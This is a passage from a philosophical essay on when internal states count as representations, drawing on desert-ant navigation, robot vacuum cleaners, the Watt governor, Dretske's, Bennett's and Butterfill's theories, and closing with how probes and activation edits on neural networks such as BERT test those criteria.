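Facchin also objects to the way Clark and Toribio use absence. He imagines Benedetta, who lands at Malpensa Airport and wants to see Milan Cathedral, about 60 kilometres away. She has never been to Milan, so she can't have a mental map of the route. She takes a train, changes to the yellow metro line, counts three stops and climbs the stairs. The cathedral is absent for nearly the whole journey, but signs, maps, her phone and passers-by give her all the directions she needs. According to Facchin, Clark and Toribio's challenge assumes that the surroundings supply no information about an absent target, which he argues is generally false.

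He is right that absence alone proves little. If somebody had drawn arrows on the floor, the beam-follower's manufacturer could give it a camera and have it follow the arrows to a dock in another room, with nothing inside that stood for the dock's location. An experimenter therefore has to remove the signs and traces of the condition as well as the condition itself. (A language model poses the same problem, since earlier text remains in its input.)

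The story does not remove the need for a stand-in. The sign for the toilets is as easy to read as the sign for the metro, and Benedetta follows the metro sign because she is going to the cathedral. Facchin anticipates this objection and replies that answering it would require an account of her inner processing, which he never set out to give. He describes himself as an opponent of representation, but his aim in this argument is only to show that the challenge does not arise. His reply is fair, but it gives us no reason to stop asking about her inner states, because our claim is about a particular state and not about what surroundings usually provide. We can also choose unusual surroundings, where every available cue is useless or misleading.

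### An ant carried away from its route

Desert ants of the genus *Cataglyphis* look for food on hot, bare ground where scent trails would not last. An ant follows a winding path until it finds food, then runs almost straight back to a nest entrance that it cannot see. To find out what guides this run, the biologist Rüdiger Wehner and his colleagues caught ants that had found food and were ready to go home, carried them to distant, unfamiliar ground, and released them.

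The ants ran in the direction that would have taken them home from where they were caught. After roughly the right distance, they stopped running straight and searched in loops around the spot where the nest would have been. If a cue from the nest had guided them, they should have headed for the real nest or wandered about.

Suppose an ant walks 30 metres east from its nest, then 40 metres north, and finds food. The nest is now √(30² + 40²) = 50 metres away in a straight line. If an experimenter carries the ant 100 metres east and releases it, the ant will run about 50 metres in the direction that would have led home from the food. It will then start searching about 100 metres due east of the nest, so its error matches the displacement in size and direction. We should expect this if a state inside the ant represents the distance and direction to the nest, and being carried did not update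 that state.

The ant still relies partly on its surroundings, because it uses the sky as a compass. But an ant that had found food on the opposite side of the nest would run the opposite way under the same sky, so the difference must come from something each ant brought with it. Biologists think the ant keeps a running total of its turns and distances as it walks, a process they call *path integration*.

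Matthias Wittlinger, Wehner and Harald Wolf later changed the length of ants' legs after the ants had reached the food. On the way home, ants on stilts ran past the place where the nest should have been, and ants with shortened legs stopped before reaching it. Apparently an ant measures distance by its steps, so changing the length of its stride changes how far it runs. This is stronger evidence than the displacement alone, since the experimenters predicted a particular error and then produced it.

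Neither experiment settles whether the state is a description or an instruction. Its content could equally be "the nest is 50 metres away on this bearing" or "run 50 metres on this bearing, then search".

### Moving the dock

The explanations are easier to separate with the cleaners, because we can change one thing at a time. Suppose the dock is by the kitchen door, both machines are in the bedroom, and their batteries are running low.

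| What someone does | Beam-follower | Mapper |
|---|---|---|
| Moves the dock to the hallway | Wanders until it picks up the beam, then drives to the hallway | Drives to the kitchen door and stops at bare floor |
| Leaves the dock in place but switches off its beam | Wanders until the battery is flat | Drives to the dock |
| Changes the stored coordinates to a spot by the bathroom | Has no coordinates to change | Drives to the bathroom |

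When the dock moves, the beam-follower reaches it and the mapper doesn't. The mapper's failure is the evidence we were looking for, because it went to the dock's old position by the kitchen door, where nothing obvious was attracting it. A groove worn in the carpet on earlier trips could have led it there, but changing the coordinates sent the mapper to the bathroom, where no groove leads, which rules this out.

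Carrying the mapper across the flat would be closer to what happened to the ants, but it would test a different state. The wheels do not turn while someone carries it, so its estimate of its own position would be wrong while the dock's coordinates would still be right. The mapper would miss the dock in either case, but after being carried it might recover, since its laser could pick out familiar walls and correct the estimate. A researcher who sees no error after such a move should check whether the system has had a chance to update before concluding that it had no stand-in.

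Decoupling also comes in degrees. A beam-follower with slow electronics might keep turning left for half a second after a chair leg blocked the beam. This very short memory of where the signal was would help the machine past chair legs but not out of the bedroom. We should report how long and over what distance a state can guide behaviour, because a yes-or-no answer would put the slow beam-follower in the same class as the mapper.

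For an internal state to stand in for an absent condition, the behaviour it drives has to fit that condition, and should change in a predictable way if we change the state. It is not enough either for the behaviour just to continue. A wind-up car keeps going after the child lets go because the coiled spring still drives the wheels, but the spring does not make the car do anything that depends on where the child is.

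### The Watt governor

The best-known dispute about decoupling concerns a device that James Watt used to keep steam engines at a steady speed. The engine turns an upright spindle from which two hinged arms hang, each with a heavy ball at the end. As the spindle turns faster, the arms swing outwards and up. A linkage from the arms narrows the throttle valve, so less steam reaches the engine and it slows down. If the engine runs too slowly, the arms drop and the valve opens.

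At a steady speed, the angle of the arms depends on how fast the spindle turns:

cos θ = g / (l × Ω²)

Here θ is the angle between the arms and the spindle, g is the acceleration due to gravity, l is the length of an arm, and Ω is the rate of turning in radians per second. With arms half a metre long, the angle is about 39 degrees at 48 turns a minute and about 57 degrees at 57 turns a minute. The angle therefore carries information about speed, and it controls the valve.

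In 1995 the philosopher Tim van Gelder denied that the angle represents the speed. He suggested asking whether describing parts of a system as representations helps us better understand how it works (quoted in Ward, 2026, *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*). He thought it doesn't help with the governor, because the equations for the arms and the engine, in which each continuously affects the other, fully explain how it works. He added that the simple match between angle and speed holds only once both have settled. If the engine suddenly speeds up, the arms take a moment to catch up.

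William Bechtel replied that the angle of the arms does stand in for the engine's speed, because the valve has no other access to that speed. An engineer who asks why the arms are there will want to know that they carry information about the speed to the valve, as a gauge does to a driver. The delay doesn't seem to me a serious problem for Bechtel's view, since a thermometer's reading also lags behind the temperature.

 

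Decoupling counts against treating the arm angle as a representation. If the belt that drives the spindle breaks, the arms drop, the valve opens fully and the engine races. The arms are then in the position that normally goes with a slow engine, so the angle is wrong if it has any content. But the angle can't help control the speed while the belt is broken, whereas the mapper's coordinates still work in a room with no signal from the dock. So a state can be open to error even if it can't guide action towards something out of reach. Whether this disqualifies the governor depends on whether a representation has to work when decoupled.

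### Perception and things that are present

It would be odd to require that representations concern absent things, because that would exclude most of perception. Someone looking at a bagel on a plate presumably represents the bagel. Shea also counts the inner states of walkers who adjust their gait to the slope of a path as representations, even though the slope is underfoot the whole time.

Many philosophers therefore require only that the state *could* occur without the thing it represents, as when someone imagines a bagel. This requirement probably adds nothing to the earlier check for error, because any state that can be wrong about whether something is present can also occur in its absence. For example, a horse state can occur when there is only a cow in the field, and the beam-follower's state can occur when the signal comes from a mirror.

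Ward describes a different kind of independence, proposed by Tyler Burge. As a plate moves away, its image on the eye shrinks, but we still see the plate as the same size. Although the plate is present throughout, the state that represents its size does not depend on any one pattern of light. Burge calls the capacity to see size this way a *perceptual constancy*, and he holds that such constancies distinguish perception from merely registering a stimulus.

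This fits perception much better, though it is hard to say how much the stimulation has to vary. The beam-follower's left receiver gets the stronger signal whether the dock is one metre or three metres away on the left, so the machine has a very modest constancy for direction. Ward points out that if moving an object back by a millimetre counts as a new stimulus, even the earliest sensory states will qualify. Burge accepts that there are borderline cases, and he does not offer constancy as an independent criterion.

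Treating decoupling as strong evidence for representation is more sensible than requiring it. Ramsey complained that receptors only relay what reaches them, which is hard to say of a state that guides an ant to an empty patch of desert. A state that fails the test may still represent something, but the claim then rests on the other steps. For the governor's arm angle, there is little evidence of representation except that it carries information the valve uses, and a gun's firing pin also carries information that another part uses.

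### States that give instructions

Testing whether the thing a state concerns is absent doesn't work for instructions. Every instruction, such as an intention to buy milk, concerns something that has not happened yet, so every instruction would pass. Ward calls states that shape what a system does *directive* and proposes a separate condition for them. On Ward's account, a directive state is a representation if and only if it makes a specific causal contribution to an outcome and can bring about that outcome through different behaviours.

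Her main example is a state in the premotor cortex, a brain region involved in planning movement, that leads a monkey to grasp things. The monkey may use different fingers for a slippery object or start with its hand in a different position, but it still grasps the object. Citing the grasp as the state's content explains how the monkey succeeds in all these circumstances. A nerve cell in the spinal cord that makes a muscle contract can do so in only one way. Ward calls that kind of state a *trigger* and says that ordinary causal explanation is enough for it. She says the same of the governor, because its arms can move the valve only through the one linkage.

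This is close to what James noticed about Romeo, but importantly, it applies to a state inside the system. The state need not have produced different behaviours already. It is enough that the state would make the monkey grasp differently if the monkey lost a finger.

The word "specific" excludes states that only support the action in a general way. Throwing a ball requires balance, but the states of the cerebellum that keep a person balanced do not have the content *throw the ball*. For Ward, a contribution is specific roughly when small changes in the state produce small changes in the outcome.

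This test may be too easy to pass, because we can always find different behaviours by describing them finely enough. A heart can beat 80 or 90 times a minute, and if those count as two ways of circulating the blood, the heart's state passes. Ward suggests that either the purpose of the explanation or the part of the system that responds to the state might settle which differences count. She admits that the first answer makes representation relative to what we want to explain, and that the second may be circular. This is a weakness of the test, but it does not affect cases where the behaviours differ as much as flying and swimming.

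Ward's account also conflicts with theories of signalling, according to which a signal is more like a command the more reliably it produces a single response. Ward replies that those theories presuppose that the signal is a representation and address only what kind it is. She accepts that, on her account, many states neuroscientists call motor commands would count as mere triggers if each can produce only one movement.

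The cleaners show why both halves of her condition matter. The beam-follower's low-battery signal meets only one. It gets the machine to its dock through many behaviours, including left turns, right turns and recoils from the furniture, but it is either on or off, so no small change in it would make the machine end up somewhere slightly different. The mapper's stored coordinates meet both halves. If an engineer shifts them by 10 centimetres, the machine takes whatever route is clear and stops 10 centimetres from its original destination.

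Those coordinates seem to be both a description and an instruction, a combination Millikan has argued is common in simple systems. After someone moves the dock to the hallway, the mapper drives to the kitchen door and stops. It has followed the instruction to go to that spot, but its battery is still flat. We can explain why only by treating the coordinates as a description of where the dock is, which is now false.

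## Check whether the content explains the behaviour

After someone moves the dock, the mapper drives to the kitchen door because its coordinates falsely place the dock there. This explanation relies on the content of the coordinates. The earlier steps established that the coordinates carry information, can be wrong, and steer the machine. A critic could accept all this and still hold that the charges in the memory chip explain the trip, and that their content adds nothing to the explanation.

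### Reasons that justify and reasons that explain

A *justificatory reason* counts in favour of an act, whether or not the agent acted on it. An *explanatory reason* explains why the agent acted, and it may be a poor reason. If the dam above a village is about to burst, everyone there has a justificatory reason to leave, including people who are asleep. If a man leaves because he believes a fortune-teller, his belief is an explanatory reason, even though it is a poor reason to leave.

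Dretske drew the distinction in his 1989 essay "Reasons and Causes". In a passage quoted in *Dretske and the causality of reasons*, he says that beliefs and desires are "our reasons for doing what we do" and, at least sometimes, "the reasons why we do it". He gives both roles to states of mind, but for our purposes it is clearer to look for the justification in the facts, because a belief can be false.

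Suppose a hiker sees a bear on the path and runs. Rangers advise against running from bears, but assume it is the best thing to do here. The bear is a good reason to run, and her belief that there is a bear explains why she runs.

The next evening she mistakes a tree stump for a bear and runs again. This time there is no bear to give her a reason to run, but her belief explains why she runs just as well as it did before, and we might still call her reasonable. Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, says that explaining an action involves giving its cause and showing what there was to be said for it from the agent's point of view. Her belief caused her to run, and it shows why running made sense to her.

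The third case is the scarlet gilia, a wildflower of the American West. It has red flowers early in the summer, when hummingbirds pollinate it. In some places the hummingbirds then leave, and the plants produce paler flowers, which the remaining hawkmoths prefer. Paler flowers help the plant once the hummingbirds have gone, but it doesn't produce them because of any thought about moths. Presumably some cue, such as day length, alters the chemistry of the petals, and plants that changed at the right time left more offspring.

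| Case | Do the conditions favour the act? | Does a thought explain it? |
|---|---|---|
| The hiker runs from a real bear | Yes | Yes |
| The hiker runs from a stump | No | Yes |
| The gilia produces paler flowers | Yes | No |

*The emergence of systematicity in minimally cognitive agents* (2013) makes the same point about the heartbeat and the excretion of bile. Both adapt to circumstances in ways that serve the animal's goals, but we can explain them without mentioning content. Plants are more controversial. Segundo-Ortin and Calvo, in *Are plants cognitive?*, dispute Fred Adams's view that plants respond only to current conditions and in a fixed way. If they are right, some plants may have states worth putting through the full series of checks. But we can't show that a plant has such states by showing that its response is useful, because the paler flowers would be just as useful if a simple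 chemical reaction produced them.

### What an error separates

When the hiker runs from a real bear, we can say that the bear made her run or that her belief did. Both are true, because the bear caused the belief. As long as the bear and the belief occur together, we can't tell from her behaviour whether we need to mention the belief to explain it.

Someone who mistakes a stump for a bear runs although there is no bear. If she is wearing headphones and doesn't notice a bear behind her, she keeps walking. In both cases, her behaviour depends on whether she believes there is a bear rather than on whether there is one. A researcher who wants to know whether a state explains an animal's behaviour should try to produce both kinds of case, because an animal that reacts to a false alarm might also react to a real threat through a process that doesn't involve that state.

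Together, the two cases show that something inside the hiker makes a difference to her behaviour, but not that its content does. A drug could make her legs twitch whether or not there was a bear, and we wouldn't explain the twitching by what the drug represents.

### The soprano and the glass

In Dretske's example, a soprano's high notes shatter a glass. She may be singing a plea for mercy, but the glass would also break if she sang nonsense at the same pitch and volume. The sounds have a meaning, but that meaning doesn't explain why the glass breaks.

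Every inner state may be like this. *It Is What You Think* quotes Dretske's description of the prevailing view among materialists, who hold that everything about the mind is physical. On that view, a brain event may mean something and affect its surroundings, but its meaning does not help explain its effects. Similarly, voltages turn the mapper's wheels, and a voltage turns a motor no matter what it represents.

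Dretske would not settle for this, because he held that we can reject at the outset any theory that makes a thing's meaning causally irrelevant. *Dretske and the causality of reasons* objects that a reason can help us understand an act without causing it. In its example, a man is about to cycle to a friend's house when his wife asks him to post a letter. If a judge asks why he posted it, he can mention that he was on his way to his friend, although his wife's request moved him to do it. This doesn't seem a good example of a reason that is not a cause. The paper itself says that his wife would not have asked if he hadn't been leaving, so his leaving was part of what led him to post the letter.

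The article also appeals to Dutch, which has one word for a cause (*oorzaak*) and another for a reason (*reden*). Dretske compared a thermostat that turns on a furnace because the room is cold with a duke who stands up because the queen has come in. Dutch requires a different word for "because" in each case. This suggests that speakers see a difference, but a reason could still be a kind of cause, just as murder is a kind of killing even though English has a separate word for it.

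### Triggering and structuring causes

Dretske answers that content and voltages explain different things. In *Psychological vs. Biological Explanations of Behavior*, he distinguishes a *triggering cause*, which sets off an effect, from a *structuring cause*, which makes the trigger produce that effect. For example, moving a computer mouse triggers the cursor's movement, while the hardware and the program are the structuring causes.

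Lockery and Stich (1989), in *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*, give another example. On a warm day, a friend's garage door suddenly opens. The heat has bent a metal strip in a thermostat, which has closed a circuit and started the motor. That explains what made the door open, but more detail about the circuit would not explain why someone connected a thermostat to a garage door. They may have wanted to cool the house or let the dog out in warm weather, or they may have done it as a joke.

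Dretske treats behaviour as a process in which an inner state causes a movement. For example, a rat behaves when one of its inner states moves its paw, but not when a scientist lifts the paw. Explaining the behaviour therefore means explaining why the inner state causes that movement and not another.

Suppose a rat gets food for pressing a lever, but only while a light is on. The rat already has an internal state that occurs when the light is on, and at first this state has no effect on its paw. After enough rewards, the state makes the rat press the lever. Electrical activity in the rat's nerves triggers each press, but the state came to control the paw because it occurred when the light was on. If it had occurred with a noise from the corridor instead, the rewards would have connected some other state to the paw. Unlike in the soprano's case, what the state indicated helps explain its effect.

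Lockery and Stich checked whether nervous systems contain anything like this. The best evidence at the time came from *Aplysia*, a sea slug that withdraws its gill when something touches its siphon, a fleshy spout. More than twenty sensory neurons respond to touch on the siphon and connect to the motor neurons that withdraw the gill. When experimenters paired activity in one sensory neuron with a shock to the tail, the gill afterwards responded more strongly to that neuron, but not to an unpaired one. The experimenters traced the change to the connection between the sensory neuron and the motor neuron. That connection existed before the training, so learning strengthened it rather than created it, but Lockery and Stich reasonably think this makes no difference to Dretske. His account requires only that learning selected the neuron's connection because the neuron indicated a certain touch.

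### Does the physics do all the work?

Ludwig objects that we can also describe structuring causes in physical terms. We can explain why one neuron's connection grew stronger by listing the chemicals released there during training, without mentioning indication. This is true, but the list leaves out why the neuron was active when the shocks arrived. For a slug in the sea, it might be because something that stings keeps brushing the same patch of skin. A physical history long enough to include those encounters would also include the correlation Dretske cares about, described in other words. It would not show that the correlation made no difference.

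Ludwig also objects that if someone had come into existence five minutes ago, we would still explain what they do by citing reasons, even though no learning has connected their internal states to their movements. The case resembles Swampman, and people who say Swampman has no thoughts will say the same here. But Ludwig is surely right about ordinary conversation, since when we ask a friend why she opened the window, we don't expect to hear how she learned to open windows.

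Ludwig's next objection is that the same belief can lead to many different acts. If you believe I insulted you, you might ignore it, answer back, hit me or plan revenge, depending on your character and your other beliefs and desires. If the belief's content explains only the movement that the state came to cause through learning, it can't explain anything new that you do. Dretske could reply that learning gives the state a role in combination with other states, rather than tying it to one movement. Ludwig doubts that learning could do this, because rewards affect the body directly and would be the same whatever distant fact the state indicated. That reason seems too weak, because the rat tastes food only if the light was on when it pressed the lever. A process that responds to food can therefore still favour a state that correlates with the light. It is harder to see how rewards alone could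 make a belief about an insult work together with everything else a person believes.

Ludwig's most serious objection is that a state gets its content too late. On Dretske's theory, a state gains control of the paw because it indicates the light, and it represents the light only once it has gained control in this way. So its representing the light can't explain how it gained control. Similarly, a firm can hire a woman because of her qualifications, but not because she is its employee.

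Dretske could try to avoid this by saying that a state represents the light if it indicated the light in the past. Ludwig replies that nearly everything would then represent something, because anything that has existed for a while has indicated something. So Dretske must either accept that tree rings have content or include a state's recruitment to control behaviour in the definition of content, in which case content cannot explain that recruitment.

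Hofmann and Schulte (2014), in *The structuring causes of behavior*, also conclude that the real structuring causes are not facts about meaning. *Can mental representations be triggering causes?* (2003) reports a common complaint that Dretske explained why a type of state causes a type of movement, but not how content matters each time the state causes a movement. The article tries to extend his account to cover this.

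Dretske answered Ludwig at a 1991 conference by saying that content at least points to the features that did the causing. Ludwig asks why we shouldn't just mention those features, namely the information that the state carried in the past. This is a good question in the rat's case, because we learn nearly as much about the pressing from "the state used to go with the light" as from "the state represents the light".

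Past information about docks explains less of the mapper's behaviour. When an engineer changes the stored coordinates to a spot by the bathroom, the machine drives there. No dock has ever stood in that spot, so coordinates with those values never carried the information that one did. To predict the trip, we need to know how pairs of numbers in general correspond to places in the flat, and what the planning program does with them. Once we know this, we know what the coordinates represent. Past information about docks doesn't replace this content, because the content covers cases that never came up.

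This doesn't make content an extra force that pushes the wheels alongside the voltages. Ludwig's own suggestion seems right to me. If we ask why his computer doesn't sink through his desk, we can answer that the desk is solid or describe the electrical forces between the two surfaces. The answers are compatible because the desk's fine structure explains why it is solid. He thinks reasons might depend on the brain in a similar way, but he admits that someone still has to say what kind of dependence would be enough.

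The comparison suggests a practical test with two parts. With the soprano, we changed the words and kept the sound, and the glass still broke. With the mapper, we can first keep the content and change what carries it, for instance by copying the coordinates to a different kind of memory chip. The machine should go to the same place. We can then change the content with the smallest possible physical change, such as flipping a single bit, and see whether the destination changes to match. If the behaviour follows the content in both cases, an explanation that mentions only the charges in one chip is incomplete.

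### Animals and people

Lockery and Stich object that Dretske's account suits the rat and the sea slug better than it suits us. They use an example of his own. Monarch butterflies store a foul-tasting poison from the milkweed they eat, and birds that have eaten monarchs learn to avoid them. Viceroy butterflies look like monarchs, and birds that have tried monarchs avoid viceroys too. The example assumes that viceroys are harmless to eat, as biologists then generally believed. (In 1991 David Ritland and Lincoln Brower published feeding experiments in which birds found viceroys unpalatable as well, but the argument needs only some harmless mimic.)

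A bird that has learned to avoid monarch butterflies has an internal state that correlates with monarchs, with the larger group of monarchs and viceroys, and with the smaller group of poisonous monarchs (some monarchs have stored no poison). According to Dretske, the state represents whatever explains its control over the bird's behaviour. Only the poisonous monarchs made the bird sick, so the state should represent only those.

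Lockery and Stich think this is the wrong result. Suppose pressing the lever brings food only some of the times the light in the rat's cage comes on. By the same reasoning, the rat's state represents only the flashes that went with food. Yet the rat presses the lever at the other flashes too, and can't tell the two kinds apart. It would be more natural to say that the state represents the light whenever it is on. But if a state represents everything that sets it off, the bird's state represents viceroys as well as monarchs and is never wrong, which is the disjunction problem again.

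Human beliefs are far more specific. Fred can believe there is beer in the fridge without believing there is ale. Oedipus believed Jocasta would be a good person to marry, but not that his mother would be, although they were the same woman. A man can believe the stone in his wife's ring is a diamond even if he can't tell a diamond from glass. It is hard to see how a history of rewards could distinguish the contents of such beliefs, because whatever rewarded Oedipus for approaching Jocasta also rewarded him for approaching his mother.

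Lockery and Stich allow that Dretske's explanation can be useful. A complete account of a rat's nerves would explain how it presses the lever when the light comes on, but not why its identical twin doesn't. To explain that difference, we need to know what happened to each rat. Lockery and Stich leave open, as a question for research, whether animal psychology also needs a richer notion, such as belief or misrepresentation.

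Their objection is a good reason to keep claims about content modest. A bird's refusal to eat a viceroy is evidence that some state marks insects of that appearance as bad to eat, but not that the bird has a belief about a species or about milkweed. The objection shows only that a theory built on conditioning can't account for contents as fine-grained as ours, which leaves open whether content explains what people do.

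### Bennett's unity condition

We also need a way to decide when a simpler explanation makes content unnecessary. In *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, Bennett argues that an explanation by thoughts and wants is false when one mechanism accounts for all the behaviour. For example, a thermostat behaves as if it wanted the room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit and thought that closing a switch would warm it. Bennett rejects explaining this by thoughts and wants because a single mechanism, which closes the switch at 66 degrees and opens it at 70, accounts for everything the thermostat does.

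He therefore proposes a *unity condition*. We may explain a range of behaviour by what a system wants and thinks only if:

1. A single account of this kind covers the whole range, with one kind of goal.
2. No single mechanical rule covers the same range.

For Bennett, a mechanical rule links one *sensory kind* of input to one *motor kind* of movement, perhaps with a few adjustable quantities. For example, a chameleon might flick its tongue whenever a fly comes near, in a direction set by the fly's position. If so, Bennett expects thoughtful people to give up the idea that the chameleon wants the fly and thinks it can get it.

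The hiker, by contrast, might see the bear, hear it growl, find fresh tracks or listen to a ranger's warning, and then run, climb into a car or stay in the hut. The inputs share no particular sight or sound, but each is evidence of a bear. Bennett calls such a group an *evidential kind*. Her movements have nothing in common except that each is a way to avoid a bear. If we leave out what she thinks, we have a long list of separate rules linking inputs to movements, and we can't explain why they belong together.

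We have to classify stimuli by the animal's senses rather than our own. An animal might seem to recognise fear in others from many different signs but might only be detecting one smell that accompanies them all. A single mechanical rule would then cover its responses, and we would not have noticed because we can't smell it.

Bennett also uses the condition to decide which thought an animal has. Some monkeys give a particular cry when a leopard is near, and the others climb trees. The caller might want the others to climb, or might want them to believe that there is a leopard. The simpler goal, getting them to climb, explains every cry if the caller gives it only when the others are on the ground. It doesn't explain cries given when the caller can see that the others are all in trees already. *How is Cognitive Ethology Possible?* states the general rule that we should attribute a particular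 belief to an animal only if we need the concept of what it believes to specify the circumstances in which it acts.

Donald Davidson objected that an animal might then lose its thoughts because scientists discovered how its brain works. Bennett replied that the existence of a single mechanism matters, whether or not anyone knows about it. Christopher Peacocke objected that a creature with only one way of catching flies could still be catching them on purpose. Bennett answered that such a creature meets his condition if many different cues lead to the same movement, but he sees no reason to mention thoughts if one kind of stimulus always leads to one kind of movement.

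The condition sensibly counts against the gilia, provided that a single cue changes the colour of its flowers. It also counts against the beam-follower, because a single rule explains its steering, which is that it turns towards the stronger signal. The mapper's trips can begin in any room, with any pattern of laser echoes, and take any clear route. Its battery is low on every trip, but we can't predict from that where it will go. A rule that predicted its destination would have to mention the stored coordinates and how they correspond to places, even if we called the whole planning program one mechanism.

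Bennett's condition is too strict as a test for representation in general. He designed it for thoughts and wants, but a state can have content without being either. A single fixed mechanism in the brain might produce a state that represents the direction of a sound or the edge of a table, and that state could still be wrong. When a state fails the condition, we should look for other evidence that its content explains something rather than conclude that it has no content.

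The condition is also a matter of degree. Bennett says that a pattern drawing on thousands of mechanisms strongly supports explaining the behaviour by thoughts, and that cases in between give some support.

### Butterfill's two kinds of purposive action

Even if the hiker's belief explains why she runs, she may not have thought of the bear as a reason for running. In *Two kinds of purposive action*, Butterfill calls an act *information-based but unreflective* if it occurs because it is in fact reasonable, and *done for reasons* if it occurs partly because the agent finds it reasonable. His example of an unreflective act is running for the last bus. We may run without any idea whether we expect to reach the bus in time or hope that the driver will see us and wait.

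Butterfill illustrates the difference with Ashwin, who buys lilies to cheer Sarah up. Perhaps Sarah likes lilies, or dislikes them but appreciates any flowers. Either fact would justify the purchase, so we need to know which one explains it. The philosophers he calls Mentalists say that Ashwin's state of mind determines this. Teleologists, such as Millikan, say that the function of his action determines it. On their view, Sarah's liking lilies is his reason if actions of this sort normally succeed because people like the flowers they get. Butterfill thinks each side has correctly described one kind of action and wrongly extended the description to all actions.

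Butterfill's evidence that purpose does not require reflection comes from rats. Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine trained rats to press a lever for sugar solution, then made them ill so that they became averse to it. The rats did not encounter the solution again until they were back with the lever. At first they pressed as vigorously as rats that still liked sugar, but once they received some solution, they avoided it and stopped pressing. Butterfill argues that if the rats had merely associated the lever with something they now disliked, they would have pressed less from the start. He suggests that they were still trying to get sugar because they had not yet found out that they disliked it.

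The early pressing is weak evidence, because a simple habit of pressing whenever there is a lever would produce it too. In a stronger test, the rat tastes the solution somewhere without a lever. If it then presses less as soon as the lever returns, before it gets any more solution, it must be combining what it knows about the lever with what it has learned about the solution. Balleine and Dickinson have reported this result, which supports Butterfill's claim that rats act purposively, without assuming that they think about their reasons.

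For the other kind of action, Butterfill describes Tom, who overtakes recklessly to impress his passenger Ayesha, although he knows that bad driving won't impress her. His action has a purpose but is irrational by his own standards. Butterfill argues that Teleologists can't explain this, because for them a reason is a condition under which an action normally succeeds, and Ayesha's being unimpressed isn't one. To describe what is wrong with the overtaking, we have to mention what Tom himself thinks counts against it.

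John McDowell, quoted in *mcdowell on rational animals* (2010), similarly distinguishes responding to reasons from responding to reasons "as such". Melis and Monsó (2023), in *Are Humans the Only Rational Animals?*, make a comparable distinction for beliefs and argue that humans are not the only animals that form them rationally. Hurley (2003), in *Animal Action in the Space of Reasons*, argues that an animal can have its own reasons, tied to a particular context, without our full conceptual abilities, as long as it can make mistakes. Hegarty (2025), in *Practically Rational Animals*, argues that if animals work out new ways to reach their ends by practical reasoning, they are probably self-conscious.

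We can judge whether a state's content explains behaviour without deciding between these views, because an unreflective act is enough for the test. When we report the result, we have to distinguish unreflective acts from acts done for a reason the system has in mind, because it is easy to confuse "the rat pressed the lever because it represented the light" with "the rat had the light in mind as its reason".

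### An empty corner

Suppose the mapper's dock is in the corner by the kitchen door, and the owner removes it for repair. When the battery runs low, the mapper crosses the flat, stops in the empty corner and stays there until the battery runs out. Nothing in the corner counts in favour of going there, so the behaviour has an explanatory reason but no justificatory one, as with the hiker and the stump.

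The low battery triggered the trip. The engineers are part of the structuring cause, because they connected the stored coordinates to the steering so that the mapper would get home. The dock is another part, because its position when the mapper last drove off determined the coordinates. A critic could therefore explain this trip by the mapper's past surroundings, but not the trip to the bathroom, where there had never been a dock.

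If the owner puts the dock back the next day, the mapper can set off from the same spot with the same charges in its memory and make the same turns, but this time it will recharge. A record of the voltages and turns, however detailed, would be the same for both trips until the mapper reached the corner. To explain why only the second trip succeeded, we have to compare the dock's stored coordinates with its actual location.

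## Run the tests on a neural network

The mapper's engineers know where in memory its coordinates are and how to read them, so we could compare the coordinates with the dock's actual location. Because no one designed the parts of a trained neural network, nobody knows where to look for a state or how to read it. We have to find the state before we can test it with the same steps.

A network handles everything as lists of numbers. A language network turns each word, or piece of a word, into such a list and passes the lists through a series of layers. Each layer does arithmetic on them and sends the results to the next. The numbers at a given layer are the network's *activations* there. A list of 512 numbers is a point in a 512-dimensional space, so researchers often talk about *directions* among the activations. If verbs tend to lie further along some direction than nouns do, pushing a noun's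 activations that way might make the rest of the network process it as a verb.

A *probe* is a small classifier that predicts a property of the input from the network's activations. To build one for parts of speech, a researcher runs the network on a few thousand labelled sentences, records the activations at one layer, and trains the probe to give the right label for each word, leaving the network unchanged. The researcher then tests the probe on new sentences. The simplest kind is a *linear* probe, which multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. This measures how far the activations, taken together as a point in space, lie along one direction.

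### Split the network and probe for information

Harding has three criteria for saying that activations represent a property. The activations must carry information about the property, the network must use that information, and the activations must be able to misrepresent the property. Yetman rejects the third criterion. Harding's contribution is to specify an experiment for each one.

Harding first splits the network at the layer of interest. The lower part, the *encoder*, turns an input into activations, and the upper part, the *decoder*, turns activations into an output. This gives the state a producer and a consumer, as she wants the procedure to suit both Neander's kind of theory and Millikan's. She also specifies a *task*, which is a set of inputs and a measure of how good each output is.

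The state here is the whole *pattern of activations*, meaning the activations for every input in the task. A single list of numbers carries no information by itself, because information depends on variation. Similarly, we can't learn anything about the fuel from one position of a gauge's needle unless we know where else the needle might have been.

To test for information, we train a probe and look at its *loss*. For one word, this is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the probe gave to the correct label, so confident mistakes cost the most. Apart from sampling error, the average loss can't be lower than the uncertainty that would remain for someone who knew the activations. This gives a minimum for the mutual information:

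I(Z;h) ≥ H(Z) − average loss

Here Z is the property and h is the activations. If half of the words are nouns and half are verbs, H(Z) is 1 bit. A probe that always gives the correct label a probability of 0.8 has a loss of about 0.32 bits, so the activations carry at least 0.68 bits about part of speech. They may carry more, because another probe might have a lower loss.

A successful probe doesn't show how the decoder reads the information. We know all the decoder's arithmetic, but we can't point to a component that labels words as verbs. Harding therefore treats probes as *proxies* for the ways the decoder might read the activations. Following common practice, she suggests as rules of thumb that a proxy should be linear and that we should drop a probe if a smaller one of the same type does just as well. An intervention then has to work according to every successful proxy or, in practice,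 several that we have trained separately.

### Ablate, modify and correct

Harding defines three interventions by what they do to the probes. In the formulas, g(h) is a probe's answer, a(h) is the edited activations, and q is an answer we choose. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they are the same.

1. *Ablate* makes every successful proxy less certain about the property, so H(g(a(h))) > H(g(h)).
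2. *Modify* moves every successful proxy's answer closer to the one we choose, so D(q‖g(a(h))) < D(q‖g(h)).
3. *Correct* is a modify intervention in which the answer we choose is the true one.

All three must also meet a *control condition*, which requires probes for every other property to give nearly the same answers after the edit as before it. Suppose BERT has to supply the missing verb in "The man with the children … at us", and it gives "waves" a higher probability than "wave". We edit the activations to hide whether the nouns are singular or plural, and BERT now gives the two verbs equal probability. Apparently it was using whether the nouns were singular or plural. But if our edit also scrambled the information about which noun goes with the verb, that could explain the result instead. Nobody can train a probe for every other property, so researchers have to pick the ones that might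 matter.

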